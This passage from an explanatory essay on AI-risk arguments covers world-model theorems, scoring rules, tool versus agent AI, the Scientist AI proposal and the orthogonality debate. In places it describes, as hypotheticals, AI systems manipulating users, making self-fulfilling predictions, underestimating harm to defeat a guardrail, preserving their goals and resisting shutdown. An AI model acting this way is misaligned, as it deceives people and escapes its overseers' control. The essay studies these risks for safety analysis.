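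The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so it can only pick the likelier goal. Its first action shows which it has picked. If k is 2, the red goal has a 26% chance of success and the blue goal 74%, so a perfect agent presses blue. If k is 3, the red goal has a 51% chance and the blue goal 49%, so it presses red. Because it switches at 3 out of 10, we estimate that the door opens about 30% of the time. With 100 pushes instead of ten, it would switch at 35, and our estimate would be exactly right.

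An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late. If the robot had a failure rate of 0.1, it could still press blue when k was 3, because 49% is more than nine-tenths of 51%. It would then have to switch at 4, and we would estimate 40%. Longer goals reduce the error that the failure rate causes. To learn about the whole world, we repeat the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state.

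One objection is that the theorem assumes most of what it proves. An agent that can choose correctly between any two bets on a door must, in some sense, know how often the door opens, but few people would ask a robot to make such bets. Richens and colleagues reply in part that the proof needs only a small set of goals, not every goal up to depth n, and that other kinds of task would probably also work. Ordinary goals sometimes require similar comparisons, as when the maintenance robot has to judge whether it is more likely to complete the repair or find an engineer. Still, such choices might reveal only which plan is better, not the probability of each step.

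### Agents that aim only at the next step

The paper's second theorem shows that an agent can be perfect at immediate goals without knowing any of these probabilities. Suppose a robot only ever has to open a door on its next move. It needs to know whether pushing works better than pulling, but not how well either works. If both work equally well, it will behave the same way whether they succeed 1% of the time or 99%.

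Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent considers only the immediate result of its actions, nobody could use its policy even to narrow down the probabilities of what those actions will lead to. On their account, world models become necessary when an agent pursues goals with several sub-goals over several steps. This is compatible with Brooks's robots and the cart that follows a lamp, which do one thing at a time and choose what to do next based on the next observation. It is much harder to reconcile with the idea that a machine could carry out long and varied projects in the same way.

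### The experiment with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure on agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned about this world by moving around at random for between 500 and 10,000 steps. For each amount of experience, the researchers trained ten agents from different random starts and averaged the results.

Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem, which uses the worst-case failure rate, guaranteed nothing about these agents. But they did well on average, and the procedure still worked. With goals that repeated a transition up to 50 times, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of experience and 0.034 for those with 10,000. Extending the goals to 600 repetitions only reduced the more experienced agents' error to 0.031. By that point, the agents'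 knowledge of their world was presumably what limited the accuracy.

These agents used explicit world models to choose their actions. The researchers' procedure could recover the probabilities from the agents' behaviour alone, which is impressive, but the experiment doesn't show that an agent built without a world model would acquire one.

### Agents that act at random or cannot see

The original theorem doesn't cover agents that choose partly at random or agents that can't see the whole state of the world. Cifuentes (2026) extends it to both in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

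For agents that choose at random, the procedure works only if the failure rate is below one half. A robot at the sticky door that tossed a coin to decide which button to press would pick the likelier goal half the time. That is enough for a failure rate of one half, but we would learn nothing about the door. When the failure rate is below one half, the procedure still works but is less precise. If the event has a probability of 0.5 and the agent has a failure rate of 0.04, the largest possible error is about 0.18 at a depth of 51 and 0.04 at a depth of 501, compared with 0.10 and 0.03 for agents that never act at random.

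The result for agents that can't see holds even if every state looks the same, so that the agent can never tell where it is. This is possible because the goals have no deadline, so a blind robot that wanders at random will eventually bump into the door as many times as it needs to. The only decision that matters is which button to press at the start, and to choose well the robot must know how often the door opens.

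Cifuentes points out that such an agent could achieve a goal without knowing that it had, because the goals are about the real state of the world, not what the agent can observe. If the goals were stated in terms of observations, a completely blind agent could be perfect without knowing anything about the world. The result might also fail if the agent had to hurry. I think these qualifications make the result much less applicable to real machines, which usually have deadlines and have to judge their progress by what they can observe.

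Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. We can ask the robot to choose between having the door open a certain number of times in a row and having it stay shut a certain number of times in a row. If the robot prefers two failures in a row to one success, the door must open less than about 38% of the time. If it prefers one success to three failures in a row, the door must open more than about 32% of the time. These two choices place the true figure, 35%, within a narrow range. This makes it harder to dismiss the theorem as applying only to agents with impossibly broad abilities.

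### New goals and new surroundings

Earlier, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent that can adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a *causal* model, which represents what causes what.

This is more than an agent needs in order to pursue new goals in a world that stays the same. Suppose a warehouse robot has noticed that the conveyor belt is still whenever a red light is on. As long as nobody alters the warehouse, the robot can plan well without knowing whether the light stops the belt or the light turns on because the belt has stopped. If someone removes the bulb, the robot needs to know which is true, because if it thinks the light stops the belt, it will expect the belt to keep running.

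Premise 5, that a much more capable system would prevail over people, seems to require this second kind of knowledge, because people trying to stop a machine would change its surroundings. A machine that had learned only which things usually occur together could do its normal work very well and still handle such changes badly.

### Evidence from inside trained networks

Researchers can also look for a world model inside a neural network by examining its *activations*, the numbers it computes as it runs. They typically train a simpler program, called a *probe*, to read some fact about the world from these numbers. If the probe succeeds, they can alter the numbers and see whether the network behaves as though that fact had changed.

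In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They gave it only lists of moves, never a board, but they could use probes to read the position of the pieces from its activations. When they changed the represented position, the network's predictions changed to match.

The Othello network represented the present state of the board. Planning also requires representing what will happen next, and there is some evidence that networks can do this too. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned by trial and error to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Thinking ahead helps in Sokoban because a box pushed into a corner can't come out again. Nobody had given the network a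 world model, but the researchers could read from its activations where it was going to push the boxes, and they could make it follow a different plan by altering those activations.

Richens and colleagues note that it can be unclear whether the knowledge a probe finds is in the network, in the probe or partly in both. But a probe can find knowledge that their method would miss. An agent that understood its world but made planning mistakes might fail at so many goals that its choices revealed little of what it knew.

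### Good predictions from an incoherent picture

A network can make excellent predictions without having a coherent model of what it is predicting. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The networks almost always suggested legal turns and could find good routes between places. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map that those suggestions implied, it contained streets that don't exist, some of them running over others. Routes that had been reliable often failed when the researchers forced detours.

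In the 2025 study *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues trained a network on the orbits of planets. The network predicted the planets' paths well, but when the researchers trained it further to predict the forces acting on the planets, its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravity or any other sensible law.

These results don't contradict the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which applies only to agents that are good at a wide range of tasks. The taxi networks were good only at a narrow range. The theorem would lead us to expect their failures on detours, because a system with a badly wrong map should do badly at some goals. But the results do show that good performance on familiar tasks is weak evidence of an accurate world model.

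Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Models in Pieces* that real agents will always, to some degree, know some parts of the world accurately and others poorly. They prove that if an agent is imperfect and chooses its actions based only on the present state and its goal, then for any failure rate below 1, there is some goal on which it will fail more often than that. Small shortfalls build up over a long task, as prediction errors do over a long plan.

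This makes the original theorem's assumption of a single failure rate for all goals look unrealistic for very long tasks. Lu and colleagues instead test an agent's knowledge of one transition at a time, using goals that depend only on that transition. When the agent passes, they can prove more about what it knows. For an event with a probability of 0.5, a failure rate of 0.04 and a depth of 50, their formula limits the error to about 0.02 instead of 0.10. However, the test requires the true probability or a good estimate of it, so an inspector can use it to check what an agent knows about a familiar world, but not to learn about an unfamiliar one.

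They tried their test on an agent with a patchy model of a maze with 625 squares. When they placed a key and a door where the agent had passed the test, it consistently fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. When they placed a pen and paper where it had failed, it behaved erratically and often went in circles.

An incoherent world model is therefore only partly reassuring. The agent could reach the door despite being badly wrong about other parts of the maze, because its route didn't pass through them. A machine carrying out a cyberattack might likewise need accurate predictions about a few critical steps and very few about the rest of the world. Errors in a machine's world model, like gaps in its abilities, matter only if its plans would run into them.

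Lu and colleagues also show that we can easily be wrong about what an incompetent agent believes. Suppose a robot keeps pushing a door that almost never opens, although there is a ramp nearby. It may believe that the door usually opens, or it may know the truth and plan badly. They prove that when an agent does badly at a set of goals, there is always a false world model in which the same behaviour would count as good. Anyone who assumed the robot was competent would attribute that model to it.

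### Having a model without planning with it

Even where the theorem of Richens and colleagues applies, it shows only that a policy contains enough information to reconstruct a world model. The researchers acknowledge that it doesn't show that the agent uses this information to plan.

If a lookup table like Ned Block's covered every goal in some small world, it would pass all the tests at the sticky door, and we could recover the door's probability from its entries, even though the table never predicts anything. Whoever filled it in had to know how the world works, and the entries reflect that knowledge. To find out whether a system plans, we need evidence about how it chooses actions, such as the Sokoban network's response when researchers altered its plans.

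The theorem implies a limit on what any system can achieve, whether or not it plans. If part of the world is too complicated or unpredictable to model, no agent can be reliably good at long and varied tasks there from the start. Richens and colleagues say that it would have to learn as it went along, and only as fast as the world responded to its actions. A machine that thought a million times faster than a person would still have to wait for the results of a clinical trial. Quick thinking alone therefore isn't enough, but this doesn't rule out premise 2, that machines can become far better than people at achieving goals, because people face the same limit.

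Even if an agent doesn't use its world model for planning, we could recover the model and give it to a separate planning program. That program could search for good actions towards any goal, including goals the agent never pursued. Some proposals for making AI safer would use recovered models to check an agent's plans. At present, recovering a model this way is practical only in tiny worlds. The one with 20 states and 5 actions already has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state to ask about, and the maze with 625 squares has almost two million.

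## Whether a system can predict well without acting on the world

If engineers could recover a world model from an agent, perhaps they could also build the model without the agent. Such a system would estimate what will happen, or what would happen if people took some action, and people would decide what to do. Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as prediction and steering together, and they doubt that anyone can build a trustworthy superintelligence that only predicts, though other researchers are trying to design one.

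### How to score a prediction

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that there is roughly one good way to judge predictions. Suppose developers ask a system to give each possible outcome a number for how strongly it expects that outcome, then reward it in proportion to the number it gave the one that occurred. The system will learn to give every outcome an enormous number. The developers can prevent this by capping the total at 100%, but the system will then learn to claim certainty it doesn't have.

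For example, suppose the sky has an 80% chance of being blue and is otherwise grey. If the system gives blue 80% and grey 20%, its average reward is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. (The supplement gives 0.64, which leaves out the second term, but the conclusion is the same.) If it gives blue 100%, its average reward is 0.8, so it earns more by overstating its confidence.

The remedy is to reward the system by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, the score MacDermott and colleagues used for the mouse:

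| Probability given to blue | Average reward, linear | Average reward, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| 80% | 0.68 | −0.50 |
| 90% | 0.74 | −0.54 |
| 99% | 0.79 | −0.93 |
| 100% | 0.80 | Minus infinity |

The logarithmic reward is highest on average when the system reports the true probability. For any true probability p, a system that reports q earns an average reward of p × ln(q) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q), which is highest when q equals p.

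Some other rules, such as penalising squared errors, also reward honesty, but the logarithm has the further advantage of giving the same total score however we divide up a question. If a system gives the sky an 80% chance of being blue, and the ground a 50% chance of being dry if the sky is blue, then the probability of "blue and dry" is 40%. If both happen, the system scores ln(0.8) + ln(0.5) = −0.916 on two separate questions and ln(0.4) = −0.916 on the combined one.

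Yudkowsky and Soares expect good predictors with the same information to make similar predictions, because they are all predicting the same reality. Any competent system watching the sky through a webcam will expect it to be blue, grey or black, and never plaid. More data and computing power will often correct a mistaken prediction even if nobody identifies the mistake.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the destination a free parameter of steering. Two generals on opposite sides of a war can be equally skilled. Much of the skill is the same whatever the goal, just as a driving instructor can teach pupils without knowing where they will want to go. But making a system better at steering doesn't make it more likely to go where we want, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't know of any simple way to score this that a system couldn't game.

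The contrast is slightly oversimplified, because we can only score predictions about things we eventually observe. We can't directly check an estimate of what would have happened under a law that nobody passed, but we would often want to ask a superhuman predictor that kind of question.

### What the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem shows

Yudkowsky and Soares support the split between prediction and steering with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem about when we can treat an agent as maximising expected utility. It concerns choices between *lotteries*, which yield various outcomes with known probabilities. The description fits if, and only if, the agent's preferences meet four conditions:

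- **Completeness:** given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- **Independence:** mixing the same third option into two lotteries doesn't change which is better. Someone who prefers tea to coffee also prefers a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water.
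- **Continuity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B and some other gamble between them is worse. No outcome is so bad that even the tiniest risk of it outweighs everything else.

The utilities come from the agent's choices between gambles. Suppose a man's favourite holiday is a week in Rome and his least favourite is a week at home. We can give Rome a utility of 1 and home a utility of 0. If he is indifferent between a week camping and a gamble with a 70% chance of Rome and a 30% chance of home, camping has a utility of 0.7.

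Yudkowsky and Soares take the theorem to mean, roughly, that anything that pursues some outcomes over others is either inefficient or well described by a set of probabilities and a utility function. They illustrate inefficiency with Aesop's fox, who jumps for some grapes, can't reach them, and decides they are sour. If he later refuses to pay a rabbit a tiny sum to fetch them, he either wasted his energy jumping or is now missing out on grapes he wants. He would have done better to keep his beliefs about the grapes separate from his ability to get them.

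But the theorem takes the probabilities as given. A later theorem by Leonard Savage derives them from the agent's preferences, so it supports the claim about beliefs more directly. Neither theorem is about inefficiency, so people use *money pumps* to connect the conditions with it. If a woman prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, a trader can charge her a penny for each swap and return her to the drink she started with, three pence poorer. In *coherence arguments*, people generalise from such cases and conclude that advanced AI will act as if it maximised expected utility, because it won't throw away resources like this.

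*There are no coherence theorems* disputes this step, mainly by questioning completeness. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg. If it still has no preference after the dollar is added, it has a *preferential gap* between the two, so its preferences are incomplete and no utility function can represent them.

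A trader might try to exploit the gap by getting the agent to swap the egg and a dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone, which would leave the agent a dollar poorer. The agent can avoid this by never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. It turned down the egg with the dollar, so it won't accept the egg without it. The essay shows that an agent can follow this rule without ever acting against its preferences if it knows which trades are coming, can plan ahead, and has transitive strict preferences. Such an agent can therefore avoid exploitation without maximising expected utility.

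*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, which sets out the case for coherence, argues more modestly that it may make sense for us to treat a machine as if its preferences were consistent. If the machine is going in circles in a way too subtle for it to detect, we won't detect it either. This could be useful advice for someone facing such a machine, but it doesn't show what the machine's preferences would be.

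Even an agent that met all four conditions might not pursue anything we would recognise as a goal. A robot that only twitches maximises a utility function that gives 1 to every history in which it twitches and 0 to the rest. A utility function doesn't have to be simple or concern the final state of the world. Rohin Shah has argued that coherence therefore doesn't imply goal-directed behaviour. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that coherence still creates pressure towards such behaviour. This seems plausible where waste matters. A company whose purchasing software kept buying and reselling the same stock would fix the software, which would then pursue its targets more consistently.

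The theorem shows less about what capable systems must be like than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. But their point about the free parameter doesn't depend on the theorem, because an agent with preferential gaps can still want almost anything and be good at getting it.

### Whether the definition assumes the conclusion

The Reason reviewer objects to the definition because, if intelligence includes both understanding and acting, every sufficiently intelligent system is a world-shaping agent by definition. Yet an economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps predicts journey times without driving the car. Besides understanding, steering requires feedback, memory, persistent goals and some means of acting.

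Yudkowsky and Soares stipulate that intelligence includes both prediction and steering, but we could reserve "intelligence" for prediction and call the combination "competence" without making any machine safer or more dangerous. The claims that matter are about the world and don't follow from the definition: that developers will build machines that steer extremely well, that very good predictors will have to steer too, and that the machines will steer towards the wrong places.

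The objection does apply to anyone who switches between the two meanings of intelligence. We might call a system superintelligent if it forecasts elections and protein structures better than any expert, but it would be a mistake to conclude that it must have plans of its own because intelligence includes steering. In the sense the argument needs, Premise 2 requires evidence about what machines can bring about as well as what they can predict.

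The reviewer's factual claims about current systems are weaker. The reviewer describes language models as "prediction without steering" and says that the parts of AI agents that set goals and plan are traditional, interpretable software. But *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers typically make language models goal-directed by training them further to follow instructions and to produce responses that people rate highly. The tendency to pursue goals is then in the trained network, where nobody can simply read it.

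Even a model trained only to predict text can produce goal-directed behaviour. If the text so far is one side of a negotiation, the most likely continuation is whatever the negotiator would write to get a better price. A model that generates this continuation is bargaining, whether or not it has goals of its own.

### Whether good prediction needs steering

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that very good predictors must steer. Predicting the physical world requires discovering its laws, which often means designing and running experiments. A researcher who finds, halfway through building an apparatus, that the magnets are too weak has to change the plan. They add that even deciding what to think about next is a kind of steering.

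The Reason reviewer answers that this only shows that systems that can't act can't make certain predictions. A weather model that could run experiments would be more accurate, but it still couldn't control the weather. This is a fair reply for weather models, but it is less reassuring if the predictions people most want, such as whether a new drug will work, require experiments.

The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, gives the most detailed case that acting improves prediction. He says a system can choose which parts of an input to concentrate on, how long to compute, which examples to learn from, how to design its own network, and which experiments to run. Choosing well can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. Suppose a researcher can take 100 measurements to estimate the difference in yield between two crops, one with a standard deviation of 9 and the other with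 a standard deviation of 1. If she takes 50 of each, the variance of her estimate is 81/50 + 1/50 = 1.64. If she takes 90 of the more variable crop and 10 of the other, it falls to 81/90 + 1/10 = 1. With an even split, she would need 164 measurements to do as well.

A program could choose the next plot to measure for her, and it would be steering in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense. But its only goal would be an accurate estimate, and its only options would be which plot to measure. Similarly, a chess engine decides which lines to examine without trying to acquire a faster computer. A system that steers its own computation becomes dangerous only if it also represents the outside world as something it could change to improve its results. Gwern thinks there is no firm boundary between an algorithm and its environment, only many layers that the algorithm can model and control to different degrees.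 If so, developers need to explain what would keep a powerful system within the inner layers.

Whether a system can predict well without acting on the world depends partly on how its developers score it. Suppose a bank's customers trust a predictor so much that its announcements affect what they do. If it announces a 99% chance that the bank will fail, they withdraw their money, and the chance becomes 99%. If it announces 5%, they stay calm, and the chance is 5%. Both announcements are honest. But if developers reward the system after seeing what happened to the bank, its average logarithmic reward is about −0.06 for the first announcement and −0.20 for the second. The same rule rewards honesty about the sky, which predictions can't change, but here it rewards ruining the bank, because the outcome is easier to predict when the chance of failure is 99% than when it is 5%.

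If a system learns only from records that its predictions can't affect, it gains nothing in training by changing the world, however hard it works on its predictions. So good prediction does seem to require some steering, but it doesn't follow that a good predictor must pursue goals in the outside world.

### Oracles, tools and services

An *oracle* is an AI system that only answers questions. Bostrom and others have studied the idea for years, often imagining a superintelligence that already has goals and is kept in a sealed computer. Gwern lists some of the problems Bostrom found. An oracle whose goal is to answer correctly might manipulate people into asking easy questions, or simplify the world to make questions about it easier. People could misuse even a safe oracle.

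Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed *tool AI*, using Google Maps as his example. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to follow it. Karnofsky described an agent as a program that calculates the best action and carries it out, and a tool as one that calculates the best action and summarises it for a person. A tool has no reason to deceive anyone, because it isn't instructed to get the action carried out.

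However, the person may be a weak safeguard. Gwern cites Stuart Armstrong's point that a summary could leave out a plan's most important drawback, and adds that people check less as they come to trust a tool. The separation is also easy to undo, because if one program calculates the best action, anyone can write another that executes it. *Tools want to become agents* suggests that the tool might even recommend this. If someone asks for the most effective plan using the available resources, those resources include the AI, so the best plan may be to let it act.

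Google Maps also has more influence than Karnofsky's description suggests. As Gwern points out, so many drivers follow its routes that they change the traffic, sometimes for the worse. Changing traffic isn't its goal, but a system that advises millions of people affects the world even if it can't act on its own.

In his AI services proposal, the engineer Eric Drexler expects society to get general abilities from many systems that each perform a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a component, rather than from one agent with goals of its own. Developing new AI systems could itself be a service. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes Drexler as saying that his model assumes concerns about agents are important. The same post argues that tools are probably key components of any AI that reliably follows instructions, but that people who could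 build such a system could probably build a dangerous agent by the same methods. The proposal therefore offers a way to get the benefits of AI without building an agent, but it can't stop someone else from building one.

### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose *Scientist AI*, a system that explains the world and answers questions about it without pursuing goals. They argue that dangerous agency requires three things: intelligence, *affordances* (ways of acting on the world), and *goal-directedness*, which they define as preferring one outcome to another. Removing any one should prevent most ways of losing control. Scientist AI keeps its intelligence, but its affordances are restricted to stating probabilities, and it is meant to have no goals.

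They use a classifier to show what having no goals means. A classifier trained with the ordinary logarithmic score has no preference between the answers, but one trained to count one answer twice as heavily does. Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of a disease, and the classifier's training gives double weight to patients who turn out to have it. It will learn to report 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8), or 33%. Someone who knew about the weighting could correct for it, but a hidden preference would distort the answers without warning.

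Scientist AI would have a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, which answers questions by averaging over those theories. If two theories fit the evidence equally well, and one gives an action a 40% chance of causing harm while the other gives it none, the system should report 20%. An ordinary network might learn only the second theory and classify the action as safe.

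A language model learns from what people write, which includes lies, mistakes and attempts at self-preservation. *The Case for Scientist AI*, by LawZero, the nonprofit behind the project, describes how the training data would avoid this. Verified measurements, program outputs and mathematical proofs enter the data as facts, and nearly everything else enters as a record that a particular person made a statement. The system then has to estimate whether the statement is true, since its truth is one possible explanation of why the person made it. The system should learn that people try to stay alive without learning to preserve itself.

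Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, develop the idea into a formal safety argument. Its central requirement is *consequence-invariance*, which means that nothing in training may reward the predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers. This rules out the reward for ruining the bank. The predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and developers may not choose between versions of it by comparing how accurate they were after people started using them.

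It doesn't settle which of the two honest announcements to make. Bengio and colleagues leave that choice to separate software, which follows explicit rules that people can inspect. Someone still has to decide that saving the bank is better, but people can at least see that decision. The 2025 paper had instead suggested asking what would happen in a world where the predictor didn't exist or had no influence.

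The separate software also includes a guardrail. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce a deadly toxin, and the predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would. Before releasing this figure, the software has the predictor estimate how likely the answer is to cause harm and how likely the same harm would be without the answer. If the first estimate is 30%, far above the second, the software withholds the prediction.

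The predictor could defeat the guardrail by underestimating harm, so the 2026 paper tries to show that training is unlikely to produce one that does this systematically. Its main result is:

Probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

- R comes from grouping randomly initialised predictors by how well they fit the training objective. It is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group.
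- C is how much training could increase that share.

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a harmful plan would require many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training never rewards those errors for their effects.

The safety case depends on those two numbers, and nobody has measured them for a powerful system. R is especially hard to check because the dangerous cases are highly accurate networks, and randomly initialised networks are almost never accurate. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They specify what the data-labelling method must do but don't supply a finished one. They don't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or agents that people build on top of the predictor. They also concede that the system could have beliefs it can't express in words.

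The gap concerning agents matters most to the argument about danger. The 2025 paper describes how a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve some goal and having other software carry out the answers. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that the proposal neglects the consequences of success and would run into the same alignment failures as agents. That seems too pessimistic about the predictor itself, since someone would have to add the goal, deliberately or carelessly. But an excellent predictor would make a dangerous agent much easier to build. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one component of a larger system. For example, the predictor would assess an agent's proposal to install a software patch, while independent checks and operational controls provided further protection.

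### The pressure to build systems that act

Gwern also argues that people will choose agents even if tools are safer. Drivers want to arrive without driving more than they want excellent directions. Keeping a human in the loop also limits how fast a system can work. If a person takes up half the time a trading firm spends on each decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the firm's speed, and a competitor that removes the person can go much faster. In chess, teams of people and computers were stronger than computers alone for a while, but Gwern finds that by about 2007 the humans' mistakes increasingly decided games.

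He also argues that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, because it can choose to only answer. This assumes that the agent has learned when to do so. An agent that hasn't may be a worse choice than a tool, even if it is more capable.

Developments since then largely support his economic prediction. Yu (2026), in *Deep Research of Deep Research*, describes how the use of language models has broadened from answering questions to assisting people and now to acting as general-purpose agents. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, another page of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI companies are building agents because it makes business sense. Developers are automating experiments even in science, where Bengio and colleagues hope a predictor will be useful. Rowstron and Chadha (2026), in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, written for the British research funder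 ARIA, describe systems coupled to automated laboratories that form hypotheses, design and run experiments, process the results and start again.

The spread of agents shows what companies prefer to build, but it doesn't show that prediction can't be separated from action. Language models acquired much of their knowledge by predicting fixed collections of text, and developers trained them to act afterwards. This suggests that a system can learn a great deal without acting, and that most developers will still make it act.

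Bengio and colleagues anticipated this in 2025, which is one reason they designed Scientist AI to check the actions agents propose as well as to replace agents. They say that, as a guardrail, it must be at least as capable as the agent it checks. If Gwern is right that acting also makes a system better at understanding the world, that requirement will be hard to meet, because the agent will learn from its experiments as it runs them, while Scientist AI can learn from them only after someone records the results.

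## Whether any goal can go with any level of intelligence

The danger of a system that acts depends largely on what it is trying to achieve. Premise 3 is that making a system better at achieving goals doesn't determine which goals it has. If every sufficiently intelligent machine instead came to have good goals, people could build one without worrying about its goals.

### What the orthogonality thesis claims

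According to Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". He is comparing intelligence and final goals to orthogonal axes on a graph, which are at right angles, so that a point can be anywhere along one whatever its position on the other. A superintelligence might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculate digits of pi forever, or make as many paperclips as possible.

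The thesis follows almost directly from the functional definition of intelligence as skill at finding actions that achieve a goal, because that skill can serve whatever goal the system has. If an engineer set the delivery van's routing software to make journeys as long as possible, it would choose the tunnel instead of the junction plan, and its predictions would be as good as before.

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong argues that superintelligent agents with essentially any goal are possible both in theory, like AIXI, and physically. An online version of the paper suggests that "efficiency" would be a better word than "intelligence", which has too many connotations. Few people would be surprised that a very efficient machine might have a terrible goal.

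The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to represent a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom also distinguishes intelligence from rationality, which some philosophers take to include having sensible desires. Derek Parfit imagined a man who never cares about pain he will feel on a future Tuesday, and who would rather suffer agony then than the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom can accept this, because the man could still be extremely good at achieving his goals, such as getting all his dental work scheduled for Tuesdays.

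The thesis is about which agents could exist, not which ones people will build. Bostrom thinks we could sometimes predict a superintelligence's goals, for example if competent designers had chosen them or if engineers had copied the machine from a human brain. He adds that the thesis doesn't imply that it would be easy to give a machine a particular goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) puts the thesis in terms of training, which can make a system very capable without guaranteeing that it will care about human welfare or anything else in particular.

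### Müller and Cannon's objection

Müller and Cannon object that the argument shifts between two meanings of "intelligence". Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Its second is the orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

They say the first premise requires *general* intelligence. We expect to lose control because we imagine something like ourselves with much greater abilities, which would notice and get around our attempts to stop it. Skill at finding means to a given goal doesn't seem to be enough. AlphaZero chooses chess moves far better than any person, but it isn't a threat to humanity, because it has no information about the world beyond the board.

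The second premise requires *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find means to a goal without questioning the goal. People do question their goals, and someone brought up to care only about paperclips might one day decide that this was a waste of a life. A machine that greatly exceeded us in virtually all domains should be able to do the same, so a high level of general intelligence might not be compatible with every goal. Even if general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, the second premise would still be true only of the instrumental part.

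Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference with a foot soldier and a general. The soldier has much the same problem throughout the battle, which is to follow his orders and stay alive. The general must keep working out what the problem is as the situation changes, and she may decide to lose a battle to win the war. Müller and Cannon call the range of things someone treats as relevant a *frame*. An adult who lets a small child win at chess has widened the frame by remembering that the point of the game is for both of them to enjoy it.

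The general is a less helpful example for their argument than the adult. She can widen the frame a great deal by reconsidering which battles to fight, but her final goal is still to win the war, and nothing in the example requires her to ask whether her side ought to win.

### The Go player that thinks of bribery

Omohundro imagined a computer whose goal is to play chess as well as possible. It works out that it would play better with more computing power and a secure supply of electricity, and that it can't play at all if someone turns it off. To reach these conclusions, it has to think about more than chess moves. Müller and Cannon argue that if the computer can't do this, it remains a harmless chess program. If it can, they see no reason why it should stop before asking whether winning at chess is worth the harm to everyone else.

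Müller and Cannon give a similar example of a vastly improved program for playing the board game Go. People who worry about superintelligence suppose that such a program could think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or of killing all humans to improve its chances. But the same people seem to suppose it couldn't think that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, that stabbing someone hurts them and so should be avoided, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to suppose that the program could have the first kind of thought but not the second.

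They consider two ways to repair the argument. One is to say that no goal is better than any other, so there is nothing for the machine to discover by reflecting. They reply that people who warn about extinction could then call it bad only by their own standards and couldn't discuss it with anyone who disagreed. The other is to say that the machine might know what is right without being motivated to do it. They think this claim would need its own substantial defence. They accept that a highly capable instrumental system could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly, so they don't conclude that AI is safe.

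### Häggström's four cases

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. He works through four possibilities that Müller and Cannon had raised about a superintelligent machine with a bad goal:

1. It can't reflect on its goals.
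2. It can, but it doesn't.
3. It reflects on them but never revises them.
4. It revises them but doesn't act on the new ones.

Häggström rejects the first because a superintelligence could think about anything people can think about. He rejects the fourth because, in AI, a system's goal simply is what it acts to achieve. He leaves the second open. The machine would often reconsider its instrumental goals, but how often it thought about its final goal might depend on how its developers designed it.

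His defence therefore rests mainly on the third. Suppose a machine whose goal is to maximise the number of paperclips considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and its only standard is the number of paperclips. If it expects to make a trillion paperclips by keeping its goal and a thousand by changing it, it will keep its goal. This is *goal preservation*, which Bostrom calls goal-content integrity. Similarly, a mother would refuse a pill that made her delighted to see her children starve, even if she knew how happy she would be after taking it.

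Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, considers the objection that people often revise their final goals. One of his replies is that a machine's final goal may be more like our basic drives. People don't reason themselves out of wanting to breathe, even though they change careers and religions after thinking things over.

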